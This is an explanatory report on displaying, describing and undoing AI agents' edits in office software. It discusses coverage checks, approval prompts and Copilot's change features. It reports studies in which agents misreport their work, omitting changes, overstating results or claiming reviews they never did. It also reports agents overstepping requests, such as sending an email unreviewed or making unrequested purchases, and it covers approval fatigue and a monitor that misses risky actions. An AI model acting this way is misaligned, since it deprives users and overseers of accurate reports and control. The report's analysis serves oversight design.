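People need to be able to undo edits both one at a time and in bulk. If the software can only undo the entire run, the manager has to reverse 495 correct prices to fix five. But a mistake that affects all 180 shops takes an hour to reverse with single undos, at 20 seconds each. The groups in the summary are the obvious units for undoing edits in bulk.

Wikidata's users have needed both too. In *I need to reverse all Wikibase uploads/QIDs*, someone asked for six whole batches to be reversed. They had uploaded the same entries repeatedly because OpenRefine wrongly reported that the uploads had failed. Rachel_Helps instead wanted to keep the correct entries and find out which ones other people had already reversed. A reply in *Download reversions?* explained how to export the batch with a mark beside each reversed edit.

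According to EditGroups' *Reverting batches*, the tool counts how many edits in a batch people have undone by hand, because a high number suggests that the whole batch may be bad. When somebody reverses the batch, the tool skips the edits already undone. According to a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, the reversal becomes a new batch, so users can find it and, presumably, reverse it if it was a mistake.

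When business software reverses an agent's run, it also has to protect later edits. Suppose a colleague corrects Café Linde's price to €3.10 before the manager reverses the run. The software should restore the old price only if the record still contains the value the agent wrote, and list the records where it doesn't. To undo moves of files and mail, it must have saved each item's original folder, since nobody could sort 900 invoices back into twelve folders from memory. For mail, it should also restore the unread mark.

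A large undo can fail halfway. According to a comment on Wikimedia Phabricator, a user's authorisation can expire while EditGroups is still reversing a big batch. In that case, the bakery's manager would need to see "312 of 500 prices restored", with a button to continue. The same comment notes that developers of automated tools are reluctant to add the labels EditGroups needs to recognise a batch. EditGroups has also depended on a maintainer who was struggling to keep it going. Wikimedia Phabricator's *The EditGroups tool needs new maintainer(s)* explains that reversing a faulty bulk import takes much longer when the tool isn't working.

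## Should a model describe the changes, or should software compute them?

When an agent finishes editing, the manager can read a diff computed by software or a description of the changes written by a language model. The diff lists every difference in the files and properties that the software compares, but it doesn't show which differences matter.

A change description is a plain-language account of what changed. It can start with the most important edit and give the reason for it. But it can also leave out an edit, include one that never happened, or make a serious one sound harmless. For example, "Aligned the payment clause with our other contracts" could mean that a customer now has two more weeks to pay.

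### Twelve changes in three sentences

Suppose the manager asks the agent to renew the Hotel Royal's bread contract for 2027, with the new prices, and to tidy up the wording. The agent makes 12 changes:

| No. | Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Title | 2026 | 2027 |
| 2 | Hotel's address | 12 Station Road | 14 Station Road |
| 3 | Clause 1, start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
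| 4 | Clause 1, end | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2027 |
| 5 | Clause 2 | the Buyer | the Hotel |
| 6 | Clause 3, loaf | €3.00 | €3.10 |
| 7 | Clause 3, roll | €0.40 | €0.42 |
| 8 | Clause 4 | recieve | receive |
| 9 | Clause 5 | the Buyer | the Hotel |
| 10 | Clause 6, payment | within 30 days | within 45 days |
| 11 | Clause 8 | the Buyer | the Hotel |
| 12 | Clause 9 | see clause 5 | see clause 6 |

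Nobody asked for number 10. The agent copied the payment period from the mill's contract, which it had just been working on. The hotel buys about €6,000 of bread a month, so with 15 more days to pay, it will owe the bakery about €3,000 more at any given time.

The agent then reports: "I renewed the Hotel Royal's contract for 2027, with new dates and prices. I also corrected the hotel's address, a spelling mistake and a cross-reference. I changed 'the Buyer' to 'the Hotel' throughout to keep the wording consistent."

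All three sentences are true, and they cover 11 of the 12 changes, but they omit the new payment period. The manager would probably conclude that only the dates, prices and some cosmetic details had changed, and would sign the contract. The mention of the spelling mistake makes this more likely, because the manager would expect an agent that reports something so small to report a new payment period too. The diff does show the new period, but between two harmless wording changes, where a reader in a hurry might skip it.

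### Writing from memory or from a diff

An agent that has just finished a task normally describes it from whatever is still in its conversation: the request, its plan, its comments along the way and the results of its actions. After a long task, the software may have condensed much of this, as it did with Summer Yue's inbox. Alternatively, software can compute a diff first and a model can describe that. The model doesn't need to have done the work or have a record of it.

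Most measurements of how agents describe their work from memory come from programming, where researchers can compare an agent's report with a log of its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) made this comparison for 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Many of the omissions were probably harmless, since the logs include every file the agent opened but didn't change.

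The study's second finding is more worrying. When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to follow what it did. The further it strayed, the more the steps in its report resembled the plan instead. An agent that planned to leave the payment terms alone but later changed them might therefore report that they were unchanged. The study compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show how often reports get a particular edit wrong.

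In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in 435 reports against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. An office agent could make a similar mistake by correctly editing an outdated copy of a contract.

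*Babysitting AI Agents*, a 2026 study of failures described by users, counted 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misreported its own actions. One user said their agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had missed one.

An agent's claims about what it checked are especially unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five sets of files to review, two of them text documents (a software team's list of pending work and a collection of mathematical proofs). In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which have since had successors. The tasks involved reading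 rather than editing, but reports on edits often end with a claim like "I checked every clause," which a diff can't confirm.

None of these studies measures how often a description leaves out an important change. Yang and colleagues counted only false and unsupported claims, so the report on the Hotel Royal's contract would have passed as faithful.

### Do descriptions match the changes?

The largest comparison of descriptions with actual changes also comes from code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored the descriptions that agents wrote for reviewers of 23,247 proposed changes on GitHub, and found a serious mismatch in only 1.7%. But the score is a crude one, based on whether the description is long enough for the amount of code, mentions the right types of file and fits the type of task. In a sample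 that people also read, it detected only 55% of the clear mismatches.

The researchers then sorted 432 descriptions with at least a partial mismatch by their main fault. In 45%, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, and in 22% it understated how much had changed. A reader with a diff can catch the first fault by looking for the claimed change and not finding it. Understatement is the fault that matters for the hotel's contract, because the reader doesn't know there is anything to look for.

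*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more reassuring result, that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their code changes. But a score for similarity in meaning is a poor test for omissions. A description that covers 11 of 12 changes would presumably score well, whether the missing one is a spelling correction or a change to the payment period.

There is less evidence about documents, and some of it is old. In *Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), models wrote summaries of Wikipedia edits from computed diffs. The best commercial models of the time did better than Wikipedia's human editors, who often left the summary incomplete or blank. An imperfect description from a model can therefore still be an improvement. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, still lists coverage and factual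 accuracy as problems for summaries of edits to large documents.

Models may be particularly weak at handling numbers in contracts. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system that flags and rewrites unacceptable contract revisions but struggled with changes such as a bigger budget or a later milestone date. Models have improved a lot since then, but no later test in this area settles whether they now describe such changes reliably.

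It is clearer that the model should get a diff rather than two full versions to compare. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked which lines had gone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models tested, scored about 70 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. Three models scored nearly 100 when asked to find lines added to poems instead. Marking each gap raised scores on the original task by 36% on average, and a computed diff also shows where lines are missing. Surprisingly, models did worse when fewer lines were missing, and a contract with one deleted sentence is an extreme case. Current models would probably do much better, but a diff takes very little computing power to produce.

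Reading a diff seems to be the easy part of describing changes. By October 2025, the best models already did well on *Diff-XYZ* (2025), a test of handling code diffs. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) therefore urges developers to have agents describe the full set of changes instead of combining notes the agents wrote while working.

### Compute first, then describe

The two sources work best together. Software computes the list, and a model makes it readable without being able to shorten it unnoticed. The coverage check that makes this possible has five steps:

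1. Before the agent starts, software saves a copy of the file. Afterwards it compares the two versions and numbers each difference.
2. A model receives the numbered list and the user's request. It labels the items, ranks them by importance and writes a short description. After each sentence, it gives the numbers of the items that the sentence covers.
3. Software rejects any number that isn't on the list, and marks any sentence without a number as unconfirmed.
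4. Software crosses the covered items off the full list.
5. It shows whatever is left directly below the description, with the old and new wording.

If $D$ is the set of all the differences and $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are the items covered by the three sentences about the hotel's contract, the check gives

$$D \setminus (C_1 \cup C_2 \cup C_3) = \{10\},$$

since the first sentence covers items 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7, the second covers 2, 8 and 12, and the third covers 5, 9 and 11. Below the description, the manager would read: "Not mentioned above: clause 6, payment within 30 days, now within 45 days." The change that the model forgot is now the most conspicuous one on the screen.

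The links also let the manager check a sentence without reading the whole diff. Clicking on "new dates and prices" would show five items with their old and new values. Lan and colleagues describe a common scheme for labeling edits, which first separates those that keep the meaning, such as spelling and formatting, from those that change it. The display can collapse the first group and leave the second open.

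A diff doesn't show why something changed, so the model shouldn't make up a reason. *Dango* (2025), a system for cleaning up tables, gives a model a computed table diff and the user's instruction and asks what the user was trying to do. The prompt tells the model not to infer anything beyond these, and to ask a question if the purpose isn't clear. Only the agent's conversation shows that the 45 days came from the mill's contract, so the agent's memory is useful here. The display could add "Agent's explanation: copied from the flour contract", separate from the facts in the diff, and the manager would see at once that it's a bad reason.

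### What the coverage check misses

The check confirms that each item is attached to a sentence, but not that the sentence describes it correctly. If the model attaches item 10 to "new dates and prices", perhaps because 45 days looks like a date, no items are left over and the manager sees a clean result. A vaguer sentence is worse, since "I made various updates for 2027" could cover all 12 items.

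The best evidence on such labels comes from hospital documents. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 split revised hospital summaries into single edits and label each one. A model had made the revisions in imitation of clinicians, because clinicians' real revisions aren't public. GPT-5.5's labels matched those of experienced nurse practitioners in 18 of 24 cases on whether an edit changed the medical content. They matched in only 13 of 25 on whether an edit was a matter of personal taste, though the experts often disagreed with one another about that too. At the rate for medical content, about three of the 12 changes to the hotel's contract would have the wrong label. The sample is tiny and contracts may be easier to label, but a display shouldn't hide an edit just because a model labels it cosmetic.

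It would help if the display showed the old and new values next to the sentence whenever a number changes, whatever the label. That would reveal the change to the payment period, but eight of the 12 changes involve a number, including the house number and the cross-reference, so the result would be nearly as long as the diff. For a contract with a dozen changes, it may be simplest to show the whole list with the labels beside it, and keep the description for documents with eighty changes.

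A second model could check the labels, but test results are mixed. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check the coding agents' reports. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. With a guide to the typical kinds of error, it found 87%, and about nine in ten of its alarms were correct. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a much smaller model to check whether claims matched the log. It accepted 67% of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a test of whether models notice that a description doesn't match a code change, reasoning step by step reduced false alarms but made the models miss more mismatches. In DELEGATE-52, a test of delegated document editing, a model judge tracked damage to documents poorly. A checker is worth having if its makers have tested it on the kind of document it will check, but it can't replace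 the list.

The size of the items matters too. If the software compares whole paragraphs, clause 6 might be a single item containing both the new payment period and a corrected comma. A sentence about the comma would then count as covering the whole item, so the payment period would not appear among the leftovers. The right size is a single edit, which Jeong and colleagues define as the smallest change made for one reason. But software can't determine the reason for a change, and a model that splits up the edits might drop one. It's safer to have software produce small items, such as one per changed phrase, and let the model group them.

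The check also misses anything outside the diff. If the agent emailed the contract to the hotel or made it available to anyone with the link, a comparison of the text wouldn't show that, and the leftovers would be empty. So the heading should name what the software compared, for example "All changes to the text of this contract".

### Copilot and Excel's change history

Microsoft added a change history skill to Copilot in Excel in August 2026. According to Excel Blog's *What is New in Excel for August 2026* (2026), Copilot can summarise recent changes, identify who made them and explain how people and AI have modified a workbook. It can also help undo particular edits or restore formulas.

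A user can type "Catch me up on the changes to this workbook" into Copilot, or ask who changed the values on a certain sheet. They can also specify a range of cells or a period, such as the past seven days. Copilot answers from the logged history, which is a much better source than its memory of a chat and also covers changes by colleagues it never interacted with.

The log omits some changes, such as filters and formatting, so the answer can't include them. Copilot might also leave out an edit that is in the log. If the log of the bakery's sales sheet has 47 entries from the past week, for example, Copilot might summarise 46 of them and omit the change in the tax rate from 0.20 to 0.02. Microsoft's description of the skill doesn't mention a list of entries that the answer didn't cover, so the user would have to check the answer against the Show Changes pane. Since July, Copilot in Excel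 has offered citations that link to the content behind an answer, according to Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026), but the notes don't specify whether these work for individual entries in the change history.

Excel could readily add a coverage check, because its log already lists changes separately, each with a cell, an author and a time. Below its summary, Copilot could show "46 of 47 logged changes covered", followed by the missing one, "Tax rate, C51: 0.20, now 0.02". In November, Microsoft began testing summary cards that group Copilot's edits in the pane, for people trying early versions of Excel on Windows. A card that summarises 40 edits needs the same check.

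## Should an agent ask first, or act and then report?

Even a complete list of changes is little help if the manager sees it too late to act on it. In propose-and-accept, an edit takes effect only after the user approves it. In apply-then-report, the agent makes the edit and then shows it, usually with a way to undo it. A stepwise agent is a compromise between the two. It makes a few related edits, shows the result, and waits for the user before continuing.

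### One wrong formula in each design

Suppose the manager asks the agent to add columns to the price workbook for each loaf's flour cost and profit, and then to mark the least profitable breads in red. At €520 a tonne, flour costs €0.52 a kilo. A standard loaf contains 0.6 kilos of flour, so its flour cost should be about €0.31. But the agent multiplies by the weight of the whole loaf, which is one kilo, and gets €0.52. This makes the profit 21 cents too low, and the agent wrongly marks several breads in red.

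With propose-and-accept, the manager sees "flour price × loaf weight" in a list of planned edits. The workbook hasn't changed yet, so the manager can reject the formula without having to undo anything. But the manager has to spot the mistake from the formula alone, unless the software also calculates the result.

A stepwise agent fills in the first column and stops. The manager sees €0.52 next to a standard loaf and may remember that the flour costs about 30 cents. If so, the agent corrects the formula before anything depends on it.

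If the agent applies its changes first and reports them afterward, the manager opens a finished workbook in which the bakery's bestseller is red. That is probably the most striking clue that something is wrong, but a colleague may have taken the bread off the price list by the time the manager sees it.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Approval matters most when an action can't be undone. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. After each task, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 out of 5 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks.

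Most of the students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 complained that the agent had sent it without asking. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user regrets that the agent acted without permission, even though it did the job well. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected it to stop for a review.

High stakes alone didn't have this effect. The students were least keen on approval when the agent picked out the right file for a graded assignment, which the researchers considered the highest-stakes task. But the agent only named the file, and the students could check it before handing anything in. They might have felt differently if the agent had submitted the file.

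In another case from the study, a report would have been enough. When the agent planned a schedule, 8 of the 20 students were surprised that it had also saved a file on the computer. The file was easy to delete, so one line saying that it existed would have dealt with the problem without interrupting anyone.

### Seeing the result in context

Reporting afterwards saves the user from answering questions while the agent works. It also lets them judge the result rather than a plan. In the ECHO study, people sometimes undid edits to their slides even though they had approved the plan.

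An approval prompt can also leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. If the bakery's agent asks "Send the supply contract to the mill?", the manager will say yes, having asked it to do that. But the attached contract has a mistake in clause 11, which the agent edited earlier. The prompt should therefore also list the changes to the contract.

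If the user checks only at the end, though, mistakes can accumulate. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. If any step is wrong, the user has to find the first mistake and have the agent redo everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when to stop for a check. It compares the time each check takes with the expected time for finding and repairing a mistake later. In one of the paper's examples, with five steps of varying reliability, a user who has confirmed step 1 checks again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

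The researchers tested this with 48 people, who supervised agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.54% less time with checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the checks along the way. The researchers had built mistakes into the tasks, so these checks would help less with an agent that rarely makes any. The model also counts only time, so it is a poor guide for an email that could lose a customer. It assumes that people recognise a mistake when they check, but in the researchers' earlier study of eight people, participants failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 trials.

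### PISTA, a stepwise agent for spreadsheets

The most relevant experiment for office work is by Sabouri and colleagues, who built PISTA, an Excel agent that works step by step. To guide its design, they first ran a small study in which eight people used a simple prototype to work out a food warehouse's orders. The prototype explained each step, highlighted the affected cells, and waited for a click before continuing.

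People liked the steps, but four of the eight said that highlighted cells didn't show how the agent had calculated the values. Five hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the correction would affect later steps. Very small steps felt tedious, and steps that combined too many operations were hard to check.

PISTA therefore stops only when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each stop, it shows the formula, the cells the formula uses and the reason for the change. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If later steps depend on the correction, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old one, so the user can compare the two.

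In the main study, 16 people aged 21 to 31 each did one task with PISTA and one with a simpler agent. Twelve were graduate students and the rest worked in financial analytics. The simpler agent was PISTA without its special features. It applied all its changes and wrote a summary. The tasks involved looking up prices, calculating revenue and removing duplicates, and each had five requirements.

| Measure | PISTA | Apply and summarise |
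|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

The last two differences are statistically significant, but the paper reports no significant difference for the first two. (It also gives two figures for the number of prompts people sent with PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19, against 4.00 with the other agent. Perhaps one of them leaves out corrections to single steps.)

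Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in the agent's decisions as it makes them, rather than better ways to review the finished work. The results don't support a claim that strong. People found about one more issue in every three sessions with PISTA than with the other agent, and PISTA flagged some of those issues itself. The finished spreadsheets were hardly any better, and with either agent they didn't meet about half the requirements. The study can't show a real improvement, though with only 16 people it could have missed one.

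The bigger problem is that the simpler agent gave people a summary, but not PISTA's display of formulas, source cells and reasons. So the study can't separate the effect of stopping at each step from the effect of showing more information. A fairer test would include a third agent that worked without stopping and then showed the same formulas and reasons in one list. Sabouri and colleagues propose a "semantic diff" that would work just as well after the agent has finished. It shows the one formula behind 500 changed cells instead of 500 highlights.

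The study does show that people came away understanding more. They explained the agent's work in more detail, although some may have been repeating explanations they had just read. Twelve of the 16 also felt more ownership of the result. Corrections were easier too, because people could fix one step in a few words instead of describing the whole task again. But one participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", which is worrying in a tool meant to help people check. It is also unclear how much time the extra understanding took, because the study's measures don't include how long people spent at the stops.

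### Who starts the edit in a shared document?

When several people write together, an unexpected edit can also disrupt a colleague's work. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) had 30 people in 14 teams use a shared editor with AI agents for a week, mostly on their own projects. The agents could not change the text, only put suggestions in comments, which a person had to insert and approve.

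People could ask an agent for help in a comment, or set up a task for the whole document. They could start these tasks with a button or have them run automatically, for example when everyone had gone offline. Only 7 of the 67 tasks ran automatically, and only two people wanted the agents to take more initiative. The agents in this editor couldn't change documents, but one participant still said, "You're always afraid that some changes will happen to your documents." Another had "hated the idea" of an agent doing things while they were away.

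People accepted 136 suggestions that answered a person's comment, but only 16 from the 376 comments that agents placed themselves while carrying out a task. The answers appeared in the passage the person was already working on, whereas agents carrying out a task chose where to comment and often commented all over the document. People who felt overwhelmed ignored some of these comments. The figures aren't a clean comparison of manual and automatic edits, because people had started most of the tasks with the button.

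The preference for control may depend partly on how good the agents are. The editor used GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model. Every team but one complained that it was too wordy, and the remaining team thought its output was worse than ChatGPT's. People might give a better agent more freedom, but they would still have to read whatever it put in their document.

### Approving without reading

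Propose-and-accept protects people only if they read the proposals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve too many actions stop paying close attention to them.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't by itself show that they approve automatically, since most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Plans may be easier to judge than commands, or may need changing more often.

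Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own files, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

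People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Reviewing all 18 actions took them about 142 seconds, or 8 seconds per action.

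Some of the other 40% may not have been mistakes, because an action can go beyond the request without being unwanted. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad that it did. There were also only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third contained something the user hadn't asked for. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to notice a single bad command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to what happens with a reliable agent.

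Some of Yan's participants instead set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an action beyond the request, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action separately. We can't tell from Yan's study why the rates differed, but the result shows that choosing "ask" is not automatically cautious.

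Many people eventually turn off approval prompts. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. They may have learned to trust it, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the reports of damaged or leaked files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, a prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a careful reader might have approved it.

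*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticizes commercial agents for often making users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely control. Automatic review avoids human fatigue, but Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. It also screens for dangerous actions, such as mass deletions, so it would probably allow an ordinary edit like the new notice period in clause 11.

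Better prompts can let people answer fewer questions without giving up control. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, warn that people who see too many prompts either click "Allow" by reflex or choose "Always Allow", which can permit more than they intended. For email, "Always Allow" can permit every future message to anyone, with any attachment. Their system offers narrower permissions, such as sending files from one folder to one recipient, and asks again when the agent tries to go beyond them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred it to the usual prompts. With such a system, the bakery's manager could let the agent send price lists to the Hotel Royal without asking, but would still have to approve an email to a new customer.

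### When is it worth asking?

A simple calculation shows when to ask first. Let $p$ be the chance that the action contains an unwanted change, and $c$ the chance that the user catches it in a review beforehand. Let $L$ be the extra loss if the user finds it late instead of beforehand, and $R$ the cost of the review. Asking first pays if

$$p \times c \times L > R.$$

If the user would read a report afterwards anyway, $R$ is only the extra cost of checking beforehand.

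Suppose the manager's time costs €30 an hour. At Yan's 8 seconds per action, a simple prompt costs about 7 cents. The table uses Yan's figure of roughly 60% for $c$. The other numbers are guesses for the bakery: a wrong typo correction takes two minutes to fix later, a faulty update of 200 prices takes an hour to fix, and a bad email promises a hotel a discount worth €600.

| Action | $p$ | $c$ | $L$ | $p \times c \times L$ | $R$ | Ask first? |
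|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a typo | 1% | 60% | €1 | €0.006 | €0.07 | No |
| Update 200 rows, with a two-minute preview | 10% | 60% | €30 | €1.80 | €1.00 | Yes, just |
| Email a client, with a minute to read it | 5% | 60% | €600 | €18.00 | €0.50 | Yes |

Asking about the typo takes more than ten times the effort it saves, so the agent should fix it and mention it in the report.

Whether the agent should ask before changing the 200 rows depends on the software. If the manager had to approve each row separately, the review would take about 27 minutes and cost €13, far more than it would save. If one click could restore every old price, the extra loss might fall to €5. Asking would then be worth only 30 cents, so the agent should make the change and report it. But if the update also emails each customer the new price, nobody can fully undo it, and the preview is well worth two minutes.

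The email is worth checking even if the guesses are far off. If the manager has a 60% chance of catching a bad promise, the review is worth its cost as long as at least one email in 720 contains one. If the manager were only as attentive as Anthropic's testers, with a catch rate of 13.6%, reading the email would still save about €4 for 50 cents of work. But at that rate, previewing the 200 rows would save only 41 cents and would no longer be worth it.

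Unnecessary questions therefore take up the manager's time and can also make her more likely to miss errors. If a stream of prompts about typos lowered her catch rate from 60% to 13.6%, each review of an email like this one would save the bakery about €14 less on average. An agent that asks about everything could leave the manager worse protected than one that asks only about emails and large updates.

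The calculation uses averages, so it can give too little weight to a rare disaster. A bakery that couldn't survive losing its biggest customer should review every email to that customer, even if the calculation slightly favors skipping the review. An agent that works in steps can apply the same rule at each point where it could stop, counting any later work that would build on a mistake as part of $L$. For the flour formula, the agent would stop after the first column, before calculating any profits.

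Software can't know all these numbers, but it can often tell whether it can undo an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether the action can be undone. For actions that the user can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown that lets them cancel before the agent goes ahead. Like a delay on sending email, the countdown helps only if someone is watching.

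## How have office products shown agents' edits since 2024?

In 2024, the assistants in the side panels of office programs mostly left the editing to users, who therefore had little need to see what an assistant had changed. The assistants now edit files directly, so Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have had to decide what to show users and how long to keep changes marked. Most of what is known about these displays comes from the companies' announcements and help pages, which describe what the features are supposed to do but not how well they work.

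### The side panel

Google put Gemini in a side panel in Docs, Slides and Gmail in 2024. People could use it to ask questions, get summaries and draft text, according to Neowin's *You can now add dropdowns, pivot tables, and more by prompting Gemini*. The Copilot chat in Word had similar limits. In February 2025, Hawkes asked on Microsoft's user forum, in *Copilot says 'Unfortunately, I cant make changes to your document directly'*, why Copilot gave that answer to every request, such as adding text to a footer.

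This was inconvenient, but it let the user control where the text went. If the bakery's manager had asked for a new price clause, the assistant would have written it in the panel, and the manager would have pasted it into clause 4. The 30 days in clause 11 would have stayed the same, because the manager had no reason to paste anything there. The manager would have lost this protection by pasting in a whole rewritten contract, as 17% of the people in the InkSync survey said they did with revised documents. Pasted text also looked just like the manager's own typing.

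### Copilot edits Word files directly

Microsoft launched Agent Mode, in which Copilot edits the open file, for Word and Excel in September 2025, according to Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025). In its product roadmap entry *RM499428* (2025), Microsoft gave November 2025 as the general release date for Word and promised a summary of changes within the document. The full release seems to have taken longer, since Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026) described Copilot's agentic features as newly available to everyone.

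Microsoft's roadmap entry *RM543241* (2025) planned a version of the product for people without a Copilot licence, to be ready in February 2026. After editing, Copilot would recap what it had done, and controls on the page would let the user review the changes. Direct editing then became the default from March 2026, according to Microsoft's *RM557673* (2026), though users could turn it off. About a year earlier, Copilot's chat in Word had refused to edit a footer.

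In the March entry, Microsoft calls all of Copilot's changes "fully reviewable and reversible". That is hard to reconcile with its warning that Copilot may delete comments, since someone reviewing the marked text wouldn't see that a comment was missing.

People seem to like direct editing. Technology Record's *Copilot’s agentic capabilities now generally available across Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2026) reports that, in Microsoft's figures for the month before the release, satisfaction rose by 21% in Word, 65% in Excel and 25% in PowerPoint. But these figures don't show whether people notice bad edits, because a manager who hasn't spotted the new notice period can still be satisfied.

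In some shared documents, Copilot still previews its changes in the chat, and the user has to confirm them before Copilot makes them. Microsoft's help page on editing says this happens when Copilot uses Work IQ, which draws on the user's emails, files and meetings. Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word* describes the same preview for shared documents without mentioning Work IQ, so it is unclear whether a simple rewording would trigger it.

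The preview is meant to stop people from accidentally sharing private material with collaborators. If the bakery and the mill share the contract, the preview could help keep out a rival mill's price that Copilot had found in an email. It is less useful for catching the mistake in clause 11, because the manager reads the proposed text in a chat pane, away from the rest of the contract.

### Can Copilot turn on Track Changes?

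On April 8, 2026, Hendrich announced that Copilot could turn on Track Changes and mark its edits word by word. At first, only people testing early versions of Word for Windows could use the feature. Microsoft's *MC1384426* (2026), a notice to administrators, scheduled a wider preview from mid-May and a general release on Windows and Mac between early June and early July.

However, Microsoft still said on its help page in September that Copilot "cannot turn on/off or accept/reject tracked changes". The page is probably out of date, as it seems to be about comments, so Copilot can most likely turn tracking on in current versions of Word for Windows and Mac. It is less clear whether it can do so in Word on the web, which Hendrich described as "coming soon" and the June notice doesn't list.

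The help page's statement that Copilot can't accept or reject tracked changes may still be accurate, since neither announcement mentions that ability. The limit would be sensible because an agent that accepted its own edits would remove the marks before anyone had read them.

The manager can avoid the problem by turning on Track Changes before giving Copilot the task. According to the help page, Word then tracks Copilot's edits. This is safer than asking for tracked changes in the prompt, because Copilot might overlook the request.

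When Track Changes is off, it is unclear how Copilot's edits are marked or how long the marks last. Hendrich writes that changes are "visible by default" and that Track Changes is now easy to turn on as well, which suggests two kinds of mark. The manager might see Copilot's edits while working and then send the mill a contract with no marks in it.

Both announcements include a sample prompt that asks Copilot to turn on Track Changes and tighten a summary, rewriting whole sentences only when necessary. Another sample prompt asks Copilot to list all pending changes and open questions in a "Review Summary" at the top of the document. This list could help a colleague, but someone has to delete it before sending a contract to the other side.

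### A legal agent inside Word

*Word* (Chauhan, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, introduced a Legal Agent on April 30, 2026. The agent compares a contract clause by clause with a playbook, a company's rules on which terms it prefers or accepts. It then proposes edits as tracked changes, with links to the wording they are based on, and can add comments explaining them.

The agent uses separate software to write revisions into the file, rather than relying on a language model for every one. The software first converts the document into a form that preserves its formatting, tables and existing tracked changes, then applies the edits by fixed rules. This fits the lesson of the *Hennig* case that software should apply the marks, though the software can't check whether an edit is a good idea.

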